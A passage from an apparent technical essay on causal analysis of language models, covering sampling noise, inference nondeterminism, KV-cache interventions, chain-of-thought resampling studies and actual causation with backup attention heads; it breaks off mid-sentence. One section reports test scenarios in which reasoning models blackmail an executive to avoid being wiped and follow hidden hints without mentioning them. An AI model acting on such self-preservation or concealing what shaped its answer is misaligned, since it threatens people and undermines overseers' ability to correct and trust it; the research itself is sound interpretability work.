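Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that each token gets the same noise. Chatzi and colleagues point out that if generation restarts halfway through a reply with the original seed, the first new token gets the noise that belonged to the first token of the reply. According to FlashInfer's documentation, a request's position in the batch, the group of requests a server processes together, also affects the draw even if the seed is the same.

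The code determines the counterfactual if the question is about the whole running system. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a different system prompt would have prevented a particular harmful reply. If the server saved the random numbers used for that reply, the engineer can rerun the system with the new prompt and the same numbers. The result helps in investigating the incident, but it depends on the sampler as well as the model.

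It would be odd for the sampling code to decide what the model itself "would have said". Two companies could run identical weights with different samplers and get opposite answers, even though the network assigns the same probabilities. For a claim about the network, we can give the new probabilities or the range of answers across all correct samplers. In the example of A and B, we can say only that the chance of drawing A again lies between 0 and 0.5.

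### Different outputs without random draws

We can try to remove the noise variable by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the sampler always pick the most probable token. In practice, the same prompt can still produce different replies.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. These differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens have almost the same score.

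Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the main cause of this nondeterminism is the changing load on the server. When more people send requests, the server processes them in larger batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A common explanation is that the parts of a calculation finish in an unpredictable order on a graphics chip, but this can't fully explain the variation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

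The company sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens before diverging (Suiche, *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*). After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

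Hardware and number formats also affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that both accuracy and the length of replies varied at temperature 0. The variation was especially large in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. The study recommends using 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 16-bit ones.

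Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on the same chip and also got different outputs. When the leading tokens had close scores, they recalculated the final scores with 32-bit numbers, which raised the share of identical outputs by 22–36 percentage points on one type of chip. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, where rounding errors from earlier in the network dominated.

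When a network runs on a shared server, other people's requests can change a user's reply by changing the batch size, an effect that an SCM of a forward pass with exact arithmetic leaves out. An accurate SCM of the running program therefore includes the batch size, the chip and the number format as further exogenous variables, unless the researcher holds them constant. Unlike the noise in a sampler, these variables may not be independent of what the researcher is studying. For example, a researcher who runs all the original prompts during the day and all the patched ones at night, when the server is less busy, has confounded the effect of the patch with the effect of the server load.

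Running both versions with the same settings avoids this. A researcher who can't control the settings can send the original prompt many times without a patch, measure how much the output varies, and compare the patch's effect with that variation.

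## Text that feeds back into the model

Each new token joins the network's input, but the network can't use a token before the sampler has drawn it. Each step therefore depends only on earlier ones, so a causal diagram that gives each variable a step number has no loop. A diagram with one box for the network and one for the text appears to have a loop because it combines all the steps, which leaves arrows running both ways between the boxes.

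### Three tokens, unrolled

Earlier steps affect later ones through the text and also through numbers that the program keeps in memory. At each position, an attention head computes two vectors called a key and a value. As Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, the head then compares a third vector from the current position, the query, with all the keys so far:

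weight on position j is proportional to exp(query · keyⱼ / √D),

where D is the number of entries in each vector. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values. Since no position uses information from later ones, the keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows. The program stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

Suppose a model generates three tokens, T1 to T3, after a prompt. Let A0 be all the activations at the prompt's positions, A1 those at T1's position and A2 those at T2's position. U1 to U3 are the sampler's noise.

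- A0 = network(prompt)
- T1 = sampler(A0, U1)
- A1 = network(T1, keys and values from A0)
- T2 = sampler(A1, U2)
- A2 = network(T2, keys and values from A0 and A1)
- T3 = sampler(A2, U3)

One chain of arrows runs through the text, from A0 to T1 to A1 to T2 to A2 to T3. Three more arrows skip the text and run from A0 to A1, A0 to A2, and A1 to A2. Every arrow points to a variable later in the list, so the model is acyclic.

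The equations in the last section left out the cache. This makes no difference in a normal run because, with exact arithmetic, the program could rebuild the whole cache from the text. But it can matter if a researcher patches A0 and the sampler still draws the same T1. A1 may change if the program keeps the patched keys and values, whereas the patch has no further effect if the program rebuilds the cache from the text. Two researchers could therefore patch the same activation at the same step and measure different effects on the third token.

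The two routes also enter the network at different layers. An activation that leaves layer 5 can affect later positions through the cache only from layer 6 upwards, and the output of the last layer never enters the cache. A generated token enters at the first layer. A calculation with more successive stages than the network has layers therefore has to pass through the text.

Researchers can use the cache to give a model information without adding text to its prompt. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) supplies facts as stored keys and values.

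### When loops return

People often describe a model's reasoning with variables that have no step number. They might say, for example, that the plan and the reasoning shape each other. This merges variables from different steps, which can make the causal model cyclic.

In a made-up example, the plan is 1 if the model favours some action and 0 otherwise, and the reasoning is 1 if it supports the action. Suppose the reasoning always argues against the current plan, and the next plan follows the reasoning:

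- reasoning at step i = 1 − plan at step i
- plan at step i + 1 = reasoning at step i

If the plan starts at 1, it goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a definite value at every step. If we drop the step numbers, the equations become reasoning = 1 − plan and plan = reasoning, which have no solution. If the reasoning instead always supports the current plan, the equations without step numbers have two solutions, with both variables 0 or both 1. The equations with step numbers have only one solution because they include the first plan.

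Geiger and colleagues give a fuller example with bubble sort, an algorithm that passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The first pass turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 1, 3), and the second produces (1, 2, 3), which further passes leave unchanged. The model is acyclic if it has a separate variable for each place in the list after each pass. They then merge the passes, so that each place has a single variable whose value is its whole history, which is 2, 1, 1, … for the first place. The merged model has cycles because the histories constrain one another, since together they must form a valid run of the algorithm.

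If we keep only the requirement that another pass changes nothing, any sorted list is a solution, including (4, 7, 9). We need the starting list as an input to get the right answer. Geiger and colleagues' final model includes this input and maps each unsorted list to its sorted version.

An intervention can also destroy a solution that a cyclic model had. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, use these equations, where e₁ to e₃ are independent noise:

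- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

The equations have exactly one solution, in which x₂ = e₂ + e₃. But if someone sets x₃ to 1, the first two equations require e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero. Setting x₂ to 1 as well restores a solution, with x₁ = 1 + e₁.

Bongers and colleagues later defined a class of "simple" SCMs that avoid these problems. As *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) explains, an SCM is simple if any subset of its equations can be solved uniquely for that subset's variables, given the others. Every associational, interventional or counterfactual question about a simple SCM has a unique answer. The condition covers every subset because an intervention removes some equations and leaves the rest to be solved. The example above is not simple because the equations for x₁ and x₂ have no unique solution once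 x₃ is fixed.

Networks called deep equilibrium models do contain an equation of this kind. They apply one layer repeatedly until its output z stops changing, so that z = f(z, input), where f is the layer. If each application brings any two values of z closer together by at least a fixed factor, exactly one z satisfies the equation. Otherwise there may be several or none, and the output can depend on the starting value of z and on when the program stops. A causal model with a separate variable for each repetition is still acyclic.

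The effect of an intervention on such a network also depends on how long the intervention lasts. Suppose each repetition replaces z with 0.5z + 1, so that z settles at 2. If we overwrite z with 10 once, the next values are 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and z returns to 2. If we overwrite it at every repetition, it stays at 10.

### Four interventions on a reply

A researcher can change a language model's activations or its text, and can either let the rest of the reply change in response or hold it fixed. These two choices give the four interventions below, which measure different quantities.

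| Intervention | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change an activation at one step and let the model continue | The effect of a brief change, through the cache and any new text |
| Change the activation at every step | The effect of a lasting change in how the model computes |
| Edit a sentence and keep the later text | The effect on the answer that doesn't depend on rewriting the later text |
| Edit a sentence and let the model continue | The total effect on the answer |

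Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every position so far. If we raise the value at the first position by 1, the head's output rises by 1 at the first position, ½ at the second and ⅓ at the third. If we raise the value at every position by 1, the output rises by 1 at every position. These figures apply when the text stays the same. If either intervention causes the sampler to draw a different token, the rest of the reply can be completely different.

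Steering usually adds a vector at every step. Belitsky and colleagues argue that the effects can build up across layers and tokens until the text degrades. They instead change the cached vectors once, after the model has processed the prompt. The network doesn't recompute those vectors, so changing them in one layer can't alter the ones stored in the next.

They tested how well both methods get six models, with up to eight billion parameters, to reason step by step. When the models always picked the most probable token, changing the cache gave higher accuracy than the other method in 19 of 24 comparisons, but in only three of the six on school mathematics problems. These scores don't show whether the effects of ordinary steering build up. The methods also differ in which vectors and how many layers they change.

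The two ways of editing text can differ just as much. Suppose a model has to work out 7 × 8 + 4 and writes "7 × 8 is 56. Adding 4 gives 60." We change 56 to 54. If we keep the second sentence, the model will probably still answer 60, because it can copy 60 from that sentence. If we delete the second sentence and let the model continue, it may write 58, or it may correct the mistake. In mediation analysis, the later text is called the mediator, and keeping it unchanged isolates the edit's direct effect on the answer.

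### Resampling written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. To measure the total effect of one sentence, researchers delete it and everything after it, then let the model write on many times from that point. This works like a randomised trial. Given the text so far, only the sampler's noise determines which sentence comes next, and that noise is independent of the noise at later steps. Any difference in the answers must therefore come from the sentence. (Reusing the original noise would answer a question about one particular reply instead.)

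Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

They scored a sentence by comparing the answers that follow it with the answers that follow an alternative with a different meaning. If p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original sentence and p′(a) its probability with an alternative, the score is

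sum over all answers a of p′(a) × ln(p′(a)/p(a)).

The score is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible, because a plan can make a calculation almost inevitable without revealing its result. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with 5 × 4 = 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110). In sentence 13, the model turned to converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer didn't detect this effect, since the model hadn't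 yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed and stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence. They describe this as isolating direct effects between sentences. The wording of the sentences in between stays fixed, but their activations change and reach later sentences through the cache. The measured effect is therefore direct only if the causal model leaves out the cache. The measured effects correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of 20 solutions, but the correlation averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They acknowledge that blocking attention gives the network information outside its usual range.

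The last steps of a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. It typically jumped to a high, stable level well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. But this doesn't show that the model would ignore a different late step, such as one that pointed out an error.

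### Sentences that come back

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly and count how many attempts it takes until the content no longer reappears, a number they call the sentence's resilience.

Researchers used a test scenario in which an AI system called Alex learns from company emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 replies that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their effect on the outcome scored 0.001–0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a score of 0.002 means a shift of about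 three percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail scored higher.

This score uses only continuations in which the content never reappears, so it selects runs partly by what happens after the change. A run that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever effect the deleted sentence had. Some of the high score for planning may come from this selection. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain that way, but it measures only the effect of sentences about survival. A motive could still act without them, because the prompt contains the news of the wipe and the activations can carry it to the final email. Macar and colleagues likewise say that their result isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in these models.

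### Hand-edited and resampled sentences

In many earlier studies, researchers wrote sentences by hand and inserted them into a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared this with sampling many sentences from the model itself at the point of insertion and keeping those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also inserted sentences from other models and from the same model's other runs. They tested all four methods in the blackmail scenario, in a whistleblowing scenario, and on mathematics problems.

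The table shows how often the model's next words ignored the new sentence, and how often they changed the plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / plan changed | Mathematics: ignored / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
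| Same model, another run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the first two scenarios, the models ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones, but the two differed only modestly in how often they changed the plan. The final outcomes differed more. Sentences inserted from the other three sources had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while resampled ones eliminated it in some cases. Handwritten sentences changed the next few words in most blackmail runs, so the models must often have returned to the original plan later.

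The models ignored handwritten sentences least often in mathematics, and they ignored resampled sentences most often there. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The advantage of resampling may therefore come partly from what the sentences say. A model wrote "However, that's speculative" right after an idea about Kyle's passcode, and the sentence is about that idea, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

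Both kinds of edit are interventions, but they suit different questions. A handwritten sentence is the right way to test whether inserting a fixed warning would prevent blackmail. Resampling is better for studying the effect of expressions of doubt that the model produces itself.

Resampling can also separate a sentence's effect from its correlation with the answer. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. When the reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. But the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

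They used a related method to study hints that a model follows but doesn't mention. They gave another reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions where the note made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied its first sentence, its first two sentences, and so on, into a prompt without the note and let the model continue 100 times.

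Copying more of the text made the model give the professor's answer more often, usually with no sudden jump. The new run computes its keys and values from a prompt without the note, so only the copied text can carry the note's influence. The experiment therefore measures the note's indirect effect through the written reasoning and excludes any effect through the original cache.

### When the environment answers back

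An AI agent acts through tools, and the results become part of its input. It may run a program and receive an error message, or email a person who replies. The unrolled model then needs equations for the world outside the network:

- action at step i = sampler(network(history so far), noise)
- reply at step i = environment(state of the environment, action at step i)
- next state = environment's response to the action
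- new history = history so far + action + reply

When the model's output affects its later input through an environment, the causal graph is still acyclic if every variable has a step number. But the network doesn't contain the environment's equations, so full access to the weights no longer gives full access to the causal model. In the blackmail experiments, Kyle, who receives the threat, never answers, so the researchers could score the email by itself. Testing whether the threat would have stopped the AI from being wiped would also require a model of how Kyle responds.

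*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment with a robot policy, a network that takes in images and a written instruction, writes out its reasoning, and then outputs movements. When the researchers swapped an object named in the instruction for another, the robot failed more often. Replacing the resulting reasoning with a correct version recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Making the same swap only in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. The size of the reasoning's effect depends on what the instruction says. It also depends on the robot's surroundings, because each movement changes what the robot sees next and some wrong first moves are harder to undo than others.

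A researcher can rerun an agent in a simulated environment if they reset the environment to the same state before each run. Otherwise, a file deleted in one run will be missing from the next. A researcher who has only a transcript might edit one of the agent's commands and keep the recorded replies, which is like editing a sentence and keeping the text that followed it. The model's input could then include an error message from a command that is no longer there.

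A calculator or a database can process the new command, but a human user can't go back and answer a message the agent didn't send. The fundamental problem of causal inference returns here, so researchers have to compare groups of users or simulate them. If another language model plays the user, researchers can repeat the conversation as often as they like, but the measured effect depends on how that model responds.

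## Redundant components and the question of which one caused the output

Even when researchers can rerun a system as often as they like, the reruns may not settle which component caused a particular output. Suppose a network has two components, h1 and h2, each of which can be 0 or 1:

- h2 = 1 − h1
- output = h1 + h2

On some input h1 is 1, so h2 is 0 and the output is 1.

| Run | h1 | h2 | Output |
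|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove h1 and hold h2 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the whole output came from h1. The output's dependence on h1 appears only when we stop h2 from taking over. The equations determine every row of this table, but not which row we should use to decide what caused the output.

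### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers call this a question about actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event. The obvious test, which lawyers also use, is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two standard cases where this test fails.

In the first case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and prevents another from acting. Component h1 preempts h2 in the same way.

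In the second case, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. This is overdetermination, because both causes act and neither prevents the other. A network would have this structure if its output were the maximum of two components, a and b, and both were 1.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and later revised it. In Halpern's 2015 version, a variable's having a certain value is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions (the cause may also be a combination of several variables' values):

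1. The variable had that value, and the outcome occurred.
2. If we hold some set of other variables at their actual values, possibly none, then changing this variable prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

In the example, we take the outcome to be "the output is at least 1". If we hold h2 at its actual value of 0 and change h1 to 0, the output falls to 0, so h1 = 1 is a cause. Changing h2 to 1 can't lower the output, so h2 = 0 is not a cause. If the outcome were instead "the output is exactly 1", h2 = 0 would also be a cause, because changing h2 to 1 raises the output to 2.

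The same test identifies Suzy's throw as the cause if the model has variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. In the forest fire, neither the lightning nor the match is decisive alone, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The definition therefore counts the two together as the cause, and each as part of it.

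Under earlier versions, each one was a cause by itself, because we could imagine other variables having values they didn't actually have. This also made some odd things count as causes. Suppose candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, with no votes for a third candidate, C. Under the earlier versions, the two votes for B are among the causes of A's victory, because they would matter if eight of A's supporters had switched to C.

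What we hold fixed can matter in practice. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan. If we change her gender and let everything else respond, a variable for a failed check changes too, and she is still refused. If we hold that variable at its actual value, changing her gender reverses the decision, so her gender was an actual cause.

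Finding the right variables to hold fixed can be hard. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so when testing one head, there are 2¹⁴³ sets of other heads that could be held fixed. Halpern proves that checking whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking is even harder under earlier versions of the definition, which is one reason *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the 2015 version.

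### Does the verdict depend on the model?

Critics object that, under this definition, whether something counts as a cause can depend on which of two models of the same situation we use. If we leave h2 out of the example and include its arithmetic in the output's equation, the output is h1 + (1 − h1), which is always 1. There is no longer an h2 to hold fixed while changing h1, so h1 is no longer a cause.

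Adding a variable can also change which components count as causes. When a and b are both 1 and the output is the larger of the two, they are jointly the cause. But we can get the same output by defining c = b × (1 − a), which is 1 only when b is 1 and a is 0, and writing the output as a + c. Now b is not part of any cause, and a is a cause by itself because the output falls to 0 if we hold c at 0 and set a to 0.

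Halpern makes the same change to the forest fire example and defends the result, arguing that a modeller who adds a variable for "match only" cares whether the lightning was involved, so the verdict should reflect that. For a network, we can also ask whether the program computes c anywhere. If it does, the asymmetry between a and b is real; otherwise, we introduced it by adding c to our description.

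McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys attempts to say which models are suitable. One of McDonald's own proposals is that a model must include any variable that carries part, but not all, of one variable's influence on another. This rules out the model without h2, because h1 affects the output both directly and through h2. But in a transformer, each component reads the stream and adds to it, so nearly every later component carries part of an earlier one's influence, and the rule would require models almost as large as the network.

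A second objection is that two situations can have the same equations but seem to call for different verdicts. In a story Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and Victim survives. Let h1 = 1 mean that the coffee contains the antidote and h2 = 1 mean that it contains no poison. Then h2 = 1 − h1, and Victim survives if at least one of them is 1, just as in the network. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, but most people would say that the antidote only cancelled a danger it had created.

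Halpern replies that we should also consider what is normal. To show that the antidote was a cause, we have to imagine Assassin adding poison without the antidote being there, which contradicts the story. Halpern and Hitchcock's version of the definition excludes situations less normal than the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

In a network, the corresponding situation has h1 and h2 both at 0, which no input produces. If "normal" means "produced by some input", the reply that gives the right verdict on Bodyguard also implies that h1 is not a cause. To avoid this, we could base normality on what each component is supposed to do, but the equations don't specify that.

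### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that redundancy systematically biases interpretability research. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. If either alone can bring the third neuron close to its maximum, removing only one has little effect. A researcher who tests them separately may leave both out of the explanation.

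Mueller says that simple ablation finds a preempting cause but misses its backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, as h2 does, ablation misses both.

One remedy is to remove combinations of components. Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so Mueller suggests adding components to the set one at a time, or removing those already found and searching again. Another is to activate a component on an input where it is normally inactive. If a and b are both 0, for example, setting either to 1 raises the output to 1, so this test finds both. More varied inputs also help, because the geographical and political neurons will sometimes respond differently.

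Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles often add to each other's effects, in which case removing one still makes a measurable difference.

### Chains of dependence that break

Mueller's second argument is that each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

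The thirteen-variable network shows the same pattern if its last two weights are exactly −1. H1 affects K1, and K1 affects the output, but patching H1 leaves the output unchanged because H1's effects along its two routes to the output cancel.

This matters for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. If researchers keep only components that affect the final output, they can lose the ones that explain how an important component gets its value. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found a feature for the next item in a sequence, but no inputs to that feature. Mueller searched again with the feature's activation as the outcome and found a circuit that ran from detectors of particular numbers in the first layer, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

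Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about two neighbouring components only, and keeping some components that have no measurable effect on the output. Keeping them all would make the circuit unreadable. Varied data can also help keep it readable, because components that matter for only a few inputs then fall below the threshold for inclusion. Mueller's circuit, for example, included features for numbers inside citations, probably because of the texts in the sample.

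### What happens after an ablation

Researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then looked for compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts.

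For each layer, they measured two effects on the score of the model's preferred token: the direct effect, with later layers held at their normal values, and the total effect, which includes the later layers' responses. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's score and now lowered it less.

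The direct effect is the case of the Halpern–Pearl test that holds every other component at its actual value. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the original layer or the compensating circuit is responsible for the output, and suggested approaching the question with the theory of actual causation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens with Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the head's direct effect.

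Some of the compensation came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. If the right token's score is 10 and the scale rises by 2%, the score gains 0.2 without any other component taking over. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

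Removing a component can also stop a later one from counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, the 0.7 is self-repair, although no backup component is involved. The ablation correctly shows the head's net effect of 0.3, whereas ablating h1 shows no effect even though h1 produced the whole output.

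Later studies disagree about which mechanism is more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to indirect object identification in GPT-2. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed that name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing these heads and the eight known backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

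A fully dormant backup can provably look identical to an irrelevant component in every test of a single component in the intact network. One method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads instead did similar damage, but the figure fell to 40%, so the method wasn't simply detecting that something had broken.

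Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that compensation is a brake already at work in the normal run. They had four models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1) and measured the contribution of later components, which fitted a straight line:

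contribution = constant + γλ.

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of 81 later components. It was negative for 52 of them, so these components supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. The researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other components. They take the straight-line relationship as evidence against backup components, which they expect to stay inactive until the signal drops below some level.

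But a backup can also produce a straight line with a negative slope, as h2 = 1 − h1 does. The two mechanisms differ in the component's contribution in the normal run, which is negative for a brake and zero for a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues' best evidence is therefore that many of their components opposed the verdict before any intervention, though others on their list were inactive.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence for brakes. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had just added, even in normal runs. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output made the next layer push in the missing output's direction. The researchers caution that removal creates an unusual state and that its effect may have a different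 cause.

Both mechanisms can operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly, and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

### Sufficient, necessary, or the actual cause

When researchers say that a component "is responsible for" a behaviour, they could mean any of three things. Each needs a different experiment, and in the two-component example they give different answers:

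| Claim | Experiment | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It suffices for the output | Switch it on while the other is off | yes | yes |
| It is necessary for the output | Remove it and let the other respond | no | no |
| It produced the output in this case | Remove it and hold the other at its actual value | yes | no |

If the output instead requires both of two components, each is necessary and each helped to produce it, but neither suffices.

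To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers usually keep the circuit and ablate everything else. If the behaviour survives, the circuit can produce it when the other components take those replacement values, but other circuits may be able to produce it too. Removing the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if the behaviour disappears, this shows the effect of that particular ablation, not that the behaviour has a unique location.

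Testing the third claim requires holding the backups at their actual values. Gong and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 and froze them at their normal outputs while removing the main heads. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which supports the claim that the main heads had produced it.

Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know which set of components is necessary, including dormant backups. The third experiment is the one needed to investigate why a model gave a particular answer, but its results must be read with caution because freezing backups may put the network in a state that no input produces. Freezing the same number of unrelated heads would help show how much of the damage comes from freezing itself.

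## Which counterfactuals about a network have a definite answer

In the two-component example, whether the output would have been 0 without h1 depends on whether we hold h2 fixed. Other counterfactuals need more than a choice of what to hold fixed. The table sorts four common counterfactuals by what we have to add to the equations of the forward pass.

| Supposition | What we have to add |
|---|---|
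| This token had been different | The replacement token and, for a sampled reply, the sampler and its noise |
| This activation had been different | Its new value, and whether the input would have differed too |
| The model had not represented this concept | Which activations carry the concept, and what they would have contained instead |
| The model had been trained differently | Equations for the training, including its data and random choices |

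### A different token

A token in the prompt is exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it. We can therefore replace it, run the network again and read off the new probabilities without asking how the change came about.

A token that the model wrote has causes within the model. We can suppose that someone inserted a different token, or that different sampler noise at that step produced it. The network receives the same text either way, so the rest of the reply is the same if the later noise is the same. But if we suppose that a different prompt led to the token, that prompt also affects everything after it.

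### Two readings of a different activation

In a deterministic world, an event could have been different only if the laws or the starting conditions had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) traces the usual choice, changing the laws, to the philosopher David Lewis. In the 1970s, Lewis proposed that we keep the starting conditions and imagine a small miracle, a local violation of the laws that brings the event about. Pearl's interventions make this precise by replacing one equation and keeping the exogenous values. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every law and changes the starting conditions.

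Pearl's firing squad example shows how intervening and backtracking can give different answers. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on that rifleman alone, the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, we infer that there was no signal and no order, so the second rifleman doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives.

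In the thirteen-variable network, we can ask what the output would have been on (0,0,0,0) if H1 had been 1. Overwriting H1 gives 0.01, which means "not the same". If we backtrack, we instead change the input so that H1 is 1, which requires the first two digits to be 1 and 0. The smallest such change gives the input (1,0,0,0), and the output is again 0.01. The two readings agree because the digits affect the output only through the hidden units, which end up in the same state both times.

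They can disagree if we add a direct path from the first digit to the output:

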